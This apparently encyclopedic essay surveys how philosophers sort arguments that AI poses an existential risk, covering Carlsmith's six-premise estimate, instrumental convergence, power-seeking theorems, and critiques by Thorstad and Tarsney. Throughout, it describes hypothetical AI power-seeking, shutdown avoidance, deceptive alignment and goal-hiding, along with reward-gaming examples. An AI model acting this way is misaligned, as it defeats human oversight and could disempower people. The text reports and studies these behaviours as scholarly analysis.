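# How philosophers sort the arguments that AI is an existential risk

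## What a family of arguments is, and the claims they share

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity. It then follows the idea through Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and the mathematician Irving J. Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who drew systematic attention to it from 2002.

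People who argue that the risk is serious (called proponents here, whatever probability they assign to it) have different reasons. One proponent expects AI systems to seek power because power helps with nearly any goal. Another expects AI to improve AI at a runaway pace, and a third worries more about a long series of smaller harms that gradually weaken society. An objection that defeats one of these arguments may not affect another, so a critic needs to know which one they are answering. Philosophers have therefore begun to sort the arguments into families. A family is a group of arguments that share a conclusion and an essential premise, one that none of them can do without.

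### Existential catastrophe

The families share a conclusion about existential catastrophe, a term that authors define differently. Bostrom's *Existential Risk* defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents both definitions. Both cover more than extinction, and could include a permanent tyranny over billions of living people.

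The differences in wording affect which cases count as existential catastrophes. Suppose humans die out, and intelligent machines they made go on to build a splendid civilisation. Kasirzadeh, who deliberately limits the definition to humanity, would have to count this as an existential catastrophe. Under Bostrom's wording, that is at least debatable, since intelligent life from Earth survives and may realise its potential. Ord also takes a catastrophe to be a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that are bad in sum. Accepting this rules out slow catastrophes by definition.

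Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the possible outcomes more finely. In extinction, AI eliminates human life. In near-extinction, the human population falls drastically over thousands of years. In loss of autonomy, AI systems dominate so thoroughly that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. In loss of control, which is milder, AI systems hold political power over humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. They count all of these except loss of control as existential. Loss of control may still count as existential under Ord's formula, because a species that AI systems govern forever, however kindly, may well have lost most of its long-term potential. Two readers could therefore both expect AI systems to govern humanity and still disagree about whether that would be an existential catastrophe.

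Some authors discuss a broader category than existential risk. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, write of "catastrophic risk", which includes globally devastating harm as well as threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. An argument can show a catastrophic risk without showing an existential one, if the devastated world recovers. The meaning of "existential catastrophe" is also unsettled. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, says that the notion is not completely clear. Greaves asks, among other things, whether a definition should depend on how things actually turn out or on the prospects beforehand, and, if on the prospects, whether it should refer to lost potential or lost expected value. For sorting arguments, it is enough to define existential catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's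 potential, and to note where an author means something else.

### Arguments, scenarios and sources of danger

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. Cappelen and colleagues give a short example: AI systems will become extremely powerful; if they do, they will destroy humanity; therefore, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

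A scenario is a story of events. Kasirzadeh retells one that a well-known textbook attributes to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an advanced AI with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, seizes the Earth's resources to build supercomputers and endangers humanity. The story by itself is no reason to expect such an outcome. It illustrates premises about goals and resources that somebody has to defend separately. A critic who replies that nobody would build such a machine has therefore rejected the illustration without refuting the premises. An argument also doesn't need a specific scenario. Cappelen and colleagues make theirs while declining to say how the end would come, whether by military weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment.

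A source of danger is where the harm starts, such as a terrorist group that misuses an AI system. The same source can lead to many scenarios. Naming it is not enough for an argument, which also needs premises about what the group could do and why nobody would stop it. Bales and colleagues set aside misuse and human error and consider only risk that is supposedly intrinsic to certain kinds of AI system.

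The word "risk" causes some of the confusion. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses of it: an unwanted event that may occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the size of the harm. In "power-seeking AI is a major existential risk," the word refers to a possible event, while in "insufficient testing is a significant risk," it refers to a cause. If a list of "AI risks" includes both events and causes, its entries can overlap without contradiction, because one entry may be a cause of another.

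### Linked premises and separate arguments

Argumentation theory, the study of how people reason in ordinary language, distinguishes linked premises from convergent ones, and the same distinction helps describe how the arguments bear on each other. Premises are linked when they support a conclusion only in combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives the example of a detective who reasons that George is innocent because the murderer was very strong and George is not. Neither premise alone bears on George's guilt. Premises are convergent when each gives a separate reason for the conclusion. Hitchcock's *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) credits Stephen Thomas with first drawing the contrast in 1977, and illustrates convergence with a case against capital punishment: the punishment violates human rights codes, cannot be reversed after a mistake, and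 deters no better than a long prison term. A reader who doubts the point about deterrence still has the other two reasons.

Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, adds the serial structure, in which the conclusion of one argument serves as a premise of the next. Some of the best-known arguments about AI risk are connected in this way. Bales and colleagues present one argument from power-seeking and another from a "singularity", a burst of rapid progress once AI reaches human level. They say that the singularity, if it happens, gives one reason to expect the kind of highly capable system that the power-seeking argument needs, so the singularity argument can support one step in the power-seeking argument. That step has other support too, since vast numbers of cooperating AI copies might gain power without a singularity, and so might systems to which people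 hand power voluntarily. Rejecting the singularity therefore weakens the power-seeking argument but does not necessarily defeat it.

Hitchcock warns against a tempting confusion here. Several convergent reasons inside one argument are not the same as several complete arguments for one conclusion, such as Aquinas's five ways of proving that God exists. A reader should weigh the reasons inside one argument together, but should assess complete arguments one at a time, as if no others existed. Whether the results then add up is an open dispute. John Pollock held that a conclusion with several undefeated arguments behind it is only as well justified as the strongest of them makes it. Marcin Selinger's rival formula, which Hitchcock reports, lets them accumulate. It measures acceptability on a scale from 0 to 1, where ½ means neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and combines two arguments of strengths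 $x$ and $y$ as

$$x \oplus y = 2x + 2y - 2xy - 1.$$

Two independent arguments that each confer ¾ together confer ⅞. On Pollock's view they stay at ¾.

Within a single argument, the same formula multiplies the values of independent premises and the strength of the step to the conclusion. If that step is certain, two premises at 0.9 give 0.81, and a third at 0.9 lowers this to about 0.73. On Selinger's account, then, adding a necessary premise weakens a case, while adding an independent argument strengthens it. It therefore matters a great deal whether two "families" are two arguments or two parts of one. Selinger's rule for adding arguments also requires the new argument's premises to be independent of the existing ones. Two families that both assume, for example, that AI systems will have goals don't meet this condition, so counting them as fully independent arguments would overstate the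 case.

Separate arguments can also be incompatible. If one depends on AI progress being sudden and another on it being slow, each supports the conclusion independently, but they cannot both be sound. Finding such conflicts requires comparing the arguments' premises, because the linked-convergent distinction does not reveal them.

There is no mechanical test for whether premises support a conclusion together (a linked argument) or separately (a convergent one). Yu borrows the example of concluding that a man has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down, which can sensibly be read either way. Yu reviews five tests that vary a premise and check the effect on the conclusion, for example by supposing the premise false and asking whether any support remains. These tests can go wrong when the premises are false to begin with. "An air conditioner is cheaper than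 a fan and easier to install, so it is better" looks convergent, but because both premises are false, no support remains and the test classifies the argument as linked. Yu and Zenker (2022) had already called the problem unsolved in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*. Yu now proposes to look instead at how many recognised patterns of reasoning an argument can fit. Hitchcock thinks that in some cases there is no fact of the matter, and that a decision to split the premises can only be more or less reasonable.

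This is less damaging for arguments about AI than it sounds. One can deny a premise and see what still follows without first settling the argument's official structure. Doing this shows what the conclusion depends on, which is the main purpose of sorting these arguments.

### Two theses about goals

Two claims appear so often in the literature that they can seem to underlie every argument for AI risk. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the standard statement of both. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's example is an AI that could be highly intelligent even though its only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

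The thesis is easier to accept once one sees that Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly, and the thesis concerns only that kind of skill. Even if there are moral facts that move every fully rational being to act well, a system might plan superbly and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated motives, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long.

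The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. The thesis therefore serves mostly to rebut the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be good. It does not establish how likely anyone is to build a bad one.

The instrumental convergence thesis says that certain subgoals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI that wants only to prove mathematical theorems, which could use money to pay for research assistants and computing equipment. Bostrom's list of subgoals includes self-preservation. An agent with a goal that lies in the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has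 a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. The thesis doesn't cover every goal, since an agent that wants to do nothing has little use for money. It is also possible to reject one subgoal on the list and accept the others. Bales and colleagues cite Peter Salib's argument that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might not be able to control the goals of its improved successor.

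The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses are a good example of linked premises. Orthogonality leaves open what final goal a system will have. According to instrumental convergence, the choice of final goal matters less than one would hope, because most final goals lead to similar subgoals. An argument for catastrophe also needs the premises that systems will be capable enough to act on those subgoals and that people will build and deploy them. Both theses also presuppose that AI systems will have goals, which Eric Drexler and others think is avoidable. And both are claims about goals in general, whereas safety depends on the goals that future systems actually acquire. Bales and colleagues concede that instrumental convergence might be true but irrelevant, if training and human intentions limit real systems to goals that are not typical of the possible ones.

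Some arguments need neither thesis. A terrorist group with a powerful and perfectly obedient AI is dangerous because of what the group wants.

### Four bases of division

The main schemes sort the arguments by different criteria, and one case shows how much they differ. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a virus that kills nearly everyone.

Bales and colleagues divide arguments by their essential premise, either that advanced AI will seek power or that human-level AI will set off a singularity. The terrorist's virus fits neither group, and they say that misuse is not their subject. Kasirzadeh divides arguments by how the catastrophe comes about, either through a sudden large event or through a build-up of smaller disruptions. Where the virus belongs in this scheme depends on details missing from the example, such as whether it struck a healthy society or finished off one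 already weakened by years of lesser AI harms. Others divide arguments by the source of the danger. Cappelen and colleagues mention one such taxonomy, by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, whose headings include misuse, misalignment (AI systems with goals that their designers did not intend) and competitive races. The virus clearly belongs under misuse in this taxonomy.

Cappelen and colleagues ask which premise of the risk argument fails if humanity survives, and get four "survival stories": science hits a barrier, humanity bans the research, the AI systems have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the harmful ones. The virus is hard to fit into this scheme. They stipulate that the scientific barrier must also rule out destruction through misuse. But they allow that if a weak AI system gave only marginal help to an already formidable terrorist group, one might say that something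 other than AI destroyed humanity.

So the four bases group the arguments differently, and arguments in the same family under one scheme may fall under several headings in another.

### What a good scheme has to do

The groups should not overlap, but Cappelen and colleagues find an overlap in their own scheme. If humanity banned a line of research that would have failed anyway, both the ban and the scientific barrier would seem to explain humanity's survival. To handle this, they take the safeguards in order and ask how likely each is to work if the earlier ones have failed. This fixes the calculation, but they admit that the classification is still fuzzy.

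A scheme should also leave no gaps. Sorting by which premise fails meets this standard. If the premises entail the conclusion and the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false, so every future in which humanity survives involves a failure of the first premise or the second. The further division into four stories has no such guarantee, because these are the stories that Cappelen and colleagues consider most likely, and a fifth is logically possible. Bales and colleagues leave out misuse, which is a gap only if their two arguments are taken as a complete list.

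The premises have to be clear enough that a reader can tell when two authors share one. The usual example of an unclear term is "intelligence". Bales and colleagues report that Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's thin sense. But Müller and Cannon think AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer general intelligence that includes reflection on its own goals, and they think the thesis is false for that kind of intelligence. Treating "superintelligent AI" as one premise would hide this disagreement.

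The last test is fidelity to what authors have written, and it can conflict with the others. Authors leave premises unstated, so anyone reconstructing an argument has to supply them. The usual guide is the principle of charity, which, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, favours the reading that makes an argument as credible as possible, often by adding the weakest premise that is sufficient. This helps a reader judge whether a conclusion is true, but it can misrepresent what people have argued. Bales and colleagues point out that humans might give AI systems power-seeking goals on purpose, in which case the danger would not depend on instrumental convergence. A charitable reader could replace Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis with that premise and perhaps get a stronger argument, but it would no longer be the argument of *The Superintelligent Will*.

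## Arguments from power-seeking

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an AI system may seek power whatever its designers intended, because power helps with nearly any goal. Much more is needed to show that this motive would lead to catastrophe, and the arguments in this family differ mostly in how they try to show it.

Bales and colleagues call their version the Problem of Power-Seeking and organise it around four questions. The first is why AI systems might seek power, and the paper's answer relies on instrumental convergence. The second is why they might get it, which could happen through great ability, large numbers or people handing power over, as an army might by letting AI systems control its drones. The third is why this would be catastrophic. AI systems would compete with people for resources and influence, and might disempower people to prevent interference, or seize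 resources that people depend on. The fourth is why anyone would deploy something so dangerous. Some people won't believe in the danger, just as some are unconcerned about climate change, and companies or governments in a race may neglect safety. A system might also appear safe during development and become dangerous only after release, which is known as deceptive alignment.

The argument needs an answer to all four questions, so the answers are linked, while the reasons within each answer are mostly convergent.

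Bales and colleagues expect an objection to the fourth answer. People design these systems, and a company would hardly profit from causing a catastrophe, so it has a commercial motive to make them safe. They reply that developers may fail to foresee the bad behaviour they would need to prevent. In reinforcement learning, a system tries a task and adjusts its behaviour in response to a reward signal, without anyone specifying how it should do the task. One system was supposed to win a boat-racing game, but it was rewarded for points and learned to steer in circles collecting them. This is reward misspecification, in which designers reward the wrong thing. Another system learned to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It also learned to pick up shields, and kept doing so in places that had no monsters. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a habit that was useful in training carries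 over to situations where it isn't. Neither system was dangerous, but both behaved in ways their designers hadn't chosen.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Later authors often start from a more detailed version by Joe Carlsmith, who wrote it while working on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and made it public in April 2021. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) is about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using models of the world. Those models are accurate enough to represent what gaining power over people would make possible. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

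Joe Carlsmith's argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
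| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, for example causing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%, and says he would probably add a point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He invites readers to substitute their own numbers. For instance, a reader who is certain of the first premise and keeps the other five numbers gets about 8%.

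The second premise is open to question. Carlsmith thinks people will want APS systems mainly because planning is so useful, and he says he would take real comfort from learning that it isn't. Perhaps collections of specialised tools could do the same work. He imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings and a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical. Although none of these systems is an agent with a grand objective, together they may well form one, so splitting up the job doesn't automatically avoid the problem.

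The third premise depends largely on a distinction between two standards of safety. A fully aligned system, in Carlsmith's sense, would never misbehave because of its objectives, whatever physically possible input it received. A practically aligned system only has to avoid such misbehavior on the inputs it actually receives. Carlsmith expects full alignment to be very hard to achieve, but he is much less sure that practical alignment will be. Practical alignment is what ultimately matters, so this uncertainty is largely why he gives the premise a probability of only 40%.

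The fifth premise describes a much worse outcome than the fourth. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be a terrible failure, but people would still be in charge afterwards and would have strong reasons to respond. However, Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a single AI system to take over the world. He points out that humans have disempowered chimpanzees even though no individual human rules the planet. He also doesn't assume that AI progress will be sudden or that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace.

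Carlsmith gives the sixth premise 95%, though he says he hasn't thought about it very much. He mentions that someone might be optimistic about the future that misaligned systems would create, for example because the systems might be conscious and happy. His own concern is disempowerment that nobody chose. He allows that sharing power with AI systems might ultimately be right, and that some of them may have just claims to political rights. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines the preceding step. He mostly assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. "Disempowerment" covers losses as different as a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society and the loss of democratic control.

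Carlsmith's argument covers only catastrophes caused by misaligned systems that seek power. He calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and arises from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has failed, but it isn't misaligned. Suppose instead that a system running an electrical grid has faulty objectives that lead it to send electricity to one town and not another during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and could be very harmful, but the system isn't seeking power in the relevant sense. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations or resisted attempts to remove it from the grid. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out catastrophes from misalignment that don't involve power-seeking, as well as cases where AI empowers the wrong people. Even if every number in it is right,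 the estimate is therefore a lower bound on existential risk from AI.

### What the numbers can bear

Carlsmith returned to the argument in a 2025 book chapter, which his audio version, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, describes as a condensed form of the report. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the six premises from this chapter and names them Possibility, Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking, Disempowerment and Catastrophe. He also drops the conditions, so that each premise becomes a plain claim. The logic still holds, but Carlsmith's probabilities can be multiplied together only if the conditions are kept. The 40% for Disempowerment is his estimate for a world in which power-seeking systems have already caused enormous damage. Reading it as his forecast for the actual world would overstate his view more than sevenfold.

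Other critics argue that multiplying the probabilities can understate the risk. People are often reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so an author can lower the total just by adding premises. Carlsmith acknowledges this and tries a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. He doesn't think this removes much of the bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a state where a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid one. Under that framing, safety is the outcome that requires several things to go right.

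Carlsmith answers that a short argument can leave necessary steps unstated. That seems correct, and it means that no choice of premises is neutral. When he tested low and high values for the premises, the total probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The numbers are most useful for locating disagreements. Two people who both estimate 5% may have entirely different reasons, which the table would show.

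### Dung's stronger conclusion

In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung (2024) argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, whereas Carlsmith estimates a probability. Dung claims that AI's current level and pace of progress suggest people could build AI capable of disempowering humanity by that date, and that if they can, they will, because of incentives and the difficulty of coordinating. Dung then argues that some of these systems will be misaligned, since alignment appears to be a hard technical problem and many actors might build powerful AI. Because disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, Dung expects the misaligned systems to try it, and holds that they will succeed if they are capable of it.

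Dung's argument has a deadline thirty years later than Carlsmith's and ends at disempowerment, with no separate premise that this would be an existential catastrophe. These differences are minor. More importantly, Carlsmith has a separate premise that AI seeking power on a large scale would end up disempowering humanity, and he thinks this premise is more likely false than true. Dung includes the required capability in the first premise, so success follows if AI tries to disempower humanity.

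Dung's argument still relies on Carlsmith's fifth premise, but in a different place. Whether this is an improvement depends on what "capable" means. If it means able to overcome whatever opposition the system will actually meet, the last step is nearly trivial, but the first premise becomes very demanding. Carlsmith expects the future world to have much better defences than today's, including AI systems that people use to detect and resist other AI systems. If "capable" means only able to win in favourable conditions, the first premise is easier to accept, but the system might try and fail.

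Dung's fourth premise is also stronger than the usual instrumental convergence claim, because it concerns disempowering humanity, not just getting money or staying switched on. Thorstad's main criticism of arguments from power-seeking is that their defenders have not justified a premise this strong.

### Three strengths of instrumental convergence

Thorstad notes that one could doubt that anyone will build such powerful systems by 2070, or deny the Catastrophe premise, for example by holding that adding happy people to the world does not make it better. But Thorstad instead challenges the claim that these systems would have a motive to seek power. Proponents use instrumental convergence to support two of Carlsmith's premises. They defend Power-Seeking by arguing that power is valuable for many different goals, and Alignment Difficulty by arguing that it is hard to find useful goals for which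 power would not be valuable.

Thorstad points out that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence conflates two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as resources, would help achieve a wide range of final goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second from the first. Many later definitions, including those of Bales and colleagues and of Dung, state only Goal Realization.

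Knowing that something would be useful for one of an agent's goals isn't enough to predict what the agent will do to get it if the agent also cares about other things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

Thorstad thinks even Goal Pursuit is too weak for the argument, because it doesn't specify how much power agents will pursue. Most people pursue some money, but far fewer would rob a bank. Hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, and most people wouldn't want it even if they expected to succeed. He therefore formulates Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower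 humanity.

Carlsmith had considered a similar objection, that many people don't seem especially hungry for power. He replied that their restraint depends largely on their circumstances. Most people have little reason to devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. In Thorstad's bank robbery example, he declines power even though it would be easy to get. The two examples are compatible, since picking up a cheque hurts nobody. Human examples can't settle whether AI systems will have anything that restrains them as Thorstad's scruples restrain him.

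Thorstad may also be holding the argument to a stronger claim than it needs. Carlsmith's fifth premise says that misaligned power-seeking will disempower humanity "in aggregate". A thousand systems could each secure a moderate amount of money, computing power and political influence, and together leave people with very little, even if none of them aimed at anything like world domination. If Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about what each agent pursues, this scenario doesn't require it. But anyone who defends the argument this way has to explain why all those modest ambitions would add up rather than check each other.

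### How misaligned is misaligned?

Thorstad considers two arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The premises of the informal one, which he calls the argument from misalignment, are that people will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents and that misaligned agents would probably pursue certain things to a degree that would disempower humanity if they succeeded.

The argument works only if "misaligned" means the same thing in both premises. On the usual definitions, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. It is easy to believe that people will deploy systems with faults this small, but such systems would have no reason to disempower anyone. The second premise is plausible only if the misalignment is drastic. Thorstad suggests that a drastically misaligned agent might treat some kinds of human disempowerment as far less bad than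 it should, or might value some goal so much that the amount it could feasibly achieve would outweigh the badness of disempowering people.

Proponents cite many examples of smaller faults. One system, rewarded for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a larger-scale case in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives tumours to everyone alive so that it can test treatments.

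Thorstad replies that the real examples involve very simple systems, and that Russell's assumes a machine with a primitive grasp of instructions, whereas language models understand a great deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, what it would do if it were superintelligent and its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. He also expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as developers train systems on a wider range of situations.

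This is a fair answer to stories about genies who take wishes literally, but it is weaker against the worry that a system might understand what people want and pursue something else. Carlsmith gives the example of a version of chess in which the aim is to lose. A program built to play it won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even after it learns what people mean by "good". Thorstad's own paper also makes clear that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to further its goals by announcing the plan. The polite refusal in his conversation is therefore what one would expect from a safe model, but also from a dangerous model intelligent enough to hide its goals.

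Thorstad claims only that the argument hasn't shown that drastic misalignment will happen, not that he has shown it won't. The examples of the bucket and the chests don't justify inferring drastic faults from small ones, so proponents need a reason to think that training will produce drastic faults in systems able to act on them.

### The power-seeking theorems

Some theorists have tried to do better with mathematics. The best-known result is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), and Thorstad works through a simplified version of it. An agent moves around a finite set of states and collects a reward in each state it visits, with later rewards counting for less. A policy is a rule that tells it where to go next. The power of a state is, roughly, how well the agent can expect to do from there if it acts optimally, averaged over the different rewards that it might turn out to care about:

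$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the value of the best policy from state $s$ when the rewards are $R$, and $\gamma$ measures how patient the agent is. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because power concerns what the agent can do next. The fraction at the front keeps the total finite as the agent becomes more patient.

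The theorems are about "most" rewards, which Turner and colleagues interpret by counting the ways to shuffle any given assignment of rewards among the states. If one state offers all the options of another, after a suitable relabelling, then at least as many shuffles make it the more powerful of the two as make the other more powerful. In a second theorem, they show that, under certain conditions, moving towards the larger set of options tends to be the best choice.

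A small example shows why this matters for shutdown. Suppose a very patient agent can either enter a permanent shutdown state or enter a room with three states, where it can stay in any state or move freely between them. It will go to the most rewarding state it can reach and stay there. If four different rewards are assigned to these states in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the assignments. In the other three quarters, the agent avoids shutdown, even though nothing in the model resembles a fear of death. From results like this, Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

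Thorstad raises three objections. His earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raised five against theorems of this kind. The first of the three is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. Avoiding shutdown would help a hostile system succeed, which answers people who say that one could always switch it off, but the question at issue is whether systems will be hostile. An agent whose only goal is to save the whales also does better with more options, and it can have plenty of power in Turner's sense without disempowering anybody.

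Thorstad's second objection uses an example he calls Dreamland. In it, the single shutdown state is replaced by a large network of connected states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has a hundred states and the room has three, the best reward will be in Dreamland in 100 shuffles out of 103. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to go there. So either adding Dreamland is an absurdly easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, which means that counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

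Thorstad's third objection seems the most damaging, because it applies to any reasoning from "most" goals. An agent acts on the values it has, and the shuffled values matter only if it could easily have had them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If those two values were swapped, he would rob her, but he doubts that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more dangerous. A defender might answer that training could easily give an AI system any of a wide range of goals. That may be true, but the argument would then depend on evidence about training, and the theorem would add little.

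Thorstad draws a similar lesson from Dmitri Gallow, who argues that showing AI systems will seek power in a problematic way requires substantial assumptions about what those systems are like. Bales and colleagues observe that Gallow's negative results assume an AI system's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Critics of instrumental convergence can therefore rely on an assumption of randomness as much as its defenders do.

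### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Thorstad's working paper and to Gallow, and thinks they missed something true. He tries to show only that power is a convergent instrumental goal, and says he is unsure how much weight to give the larger argument.

In Tarsney's model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in various outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a "lottery", a set of probabilities for the outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. The agent maximises expected utility, but nobody knows its utilities, so Tarsney draws them at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance and allows any pattern of utilities, though it almost certainly won't make the agent indifferent to everything.

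Such an agent is more likely to choose one option over another if it makes available every lottery the other does and some more. With a little idealisation, this applies to survival, because a surviving agent can still do nothing and so keeps the one lottery that destruction would have left it. If an option widens the range of lotteries in every direction, as a large amount of money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even take a small enough risk to get it.

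Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and the model is less informative about such choices. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first option, since it can rule out the disaster. An agent that cares about a single outcome prefers the second, which gives it a half chance of success instead of a third. We can't say which option confers more power without knowing something about the agent. Tarsney proves more generally that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

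The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better than that, and coming very close is nearly as good. So instrumental convergence predicts most about AI systems that have a real chance of near-total control. It may predict very little in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things. Carlsmith thinks such a world could be just as dangerous. If both claims are right, the argument for that danger will have to rest on something more specific than the general usefulness of power.

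Tarsney says that an agent also has less motive to seek near-absolute power if its prospects without power are already very good. An AI system that can expect people to delete it or overwrite its goals has poor prospects, so hostile treatment would strengthen its motive to seek power, and decent treatment might weaken that motive.

This meets only part of Thorstad's challenge. Within the model, it closes the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, because an agent's utilities already include everything it cares about. An agent with scruples about robbing banks would assign low utility to outcomes that involve robbery. But the model assumes complete ignorance about those utilities, and Tarsney says he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. He also admits that one agent's gain in power need not be another's loss. If friends are ordering pizza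 and each would happily accept any other's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. An argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would have to show that AI systems and people want incompatible things and that neither will give way.

Tarsney thinks power-seeking doesn't have to be nearly certain to be worrying, and that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough. Thorstad asks whether wide ranges of agents would be likely to seek power, while a proponent like Carlsmith needs only a decent probability that some deployed systems will.

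### What evidence from AI systems can show

Many of the examples philosophers cite come from small systems in simulated worlds. OpenAI trained teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in an environment with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders got rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both sides nevertheless learned to take control of the objects. Hiders locked a ramp inside their room so that the seekers couldn't use it to get in.

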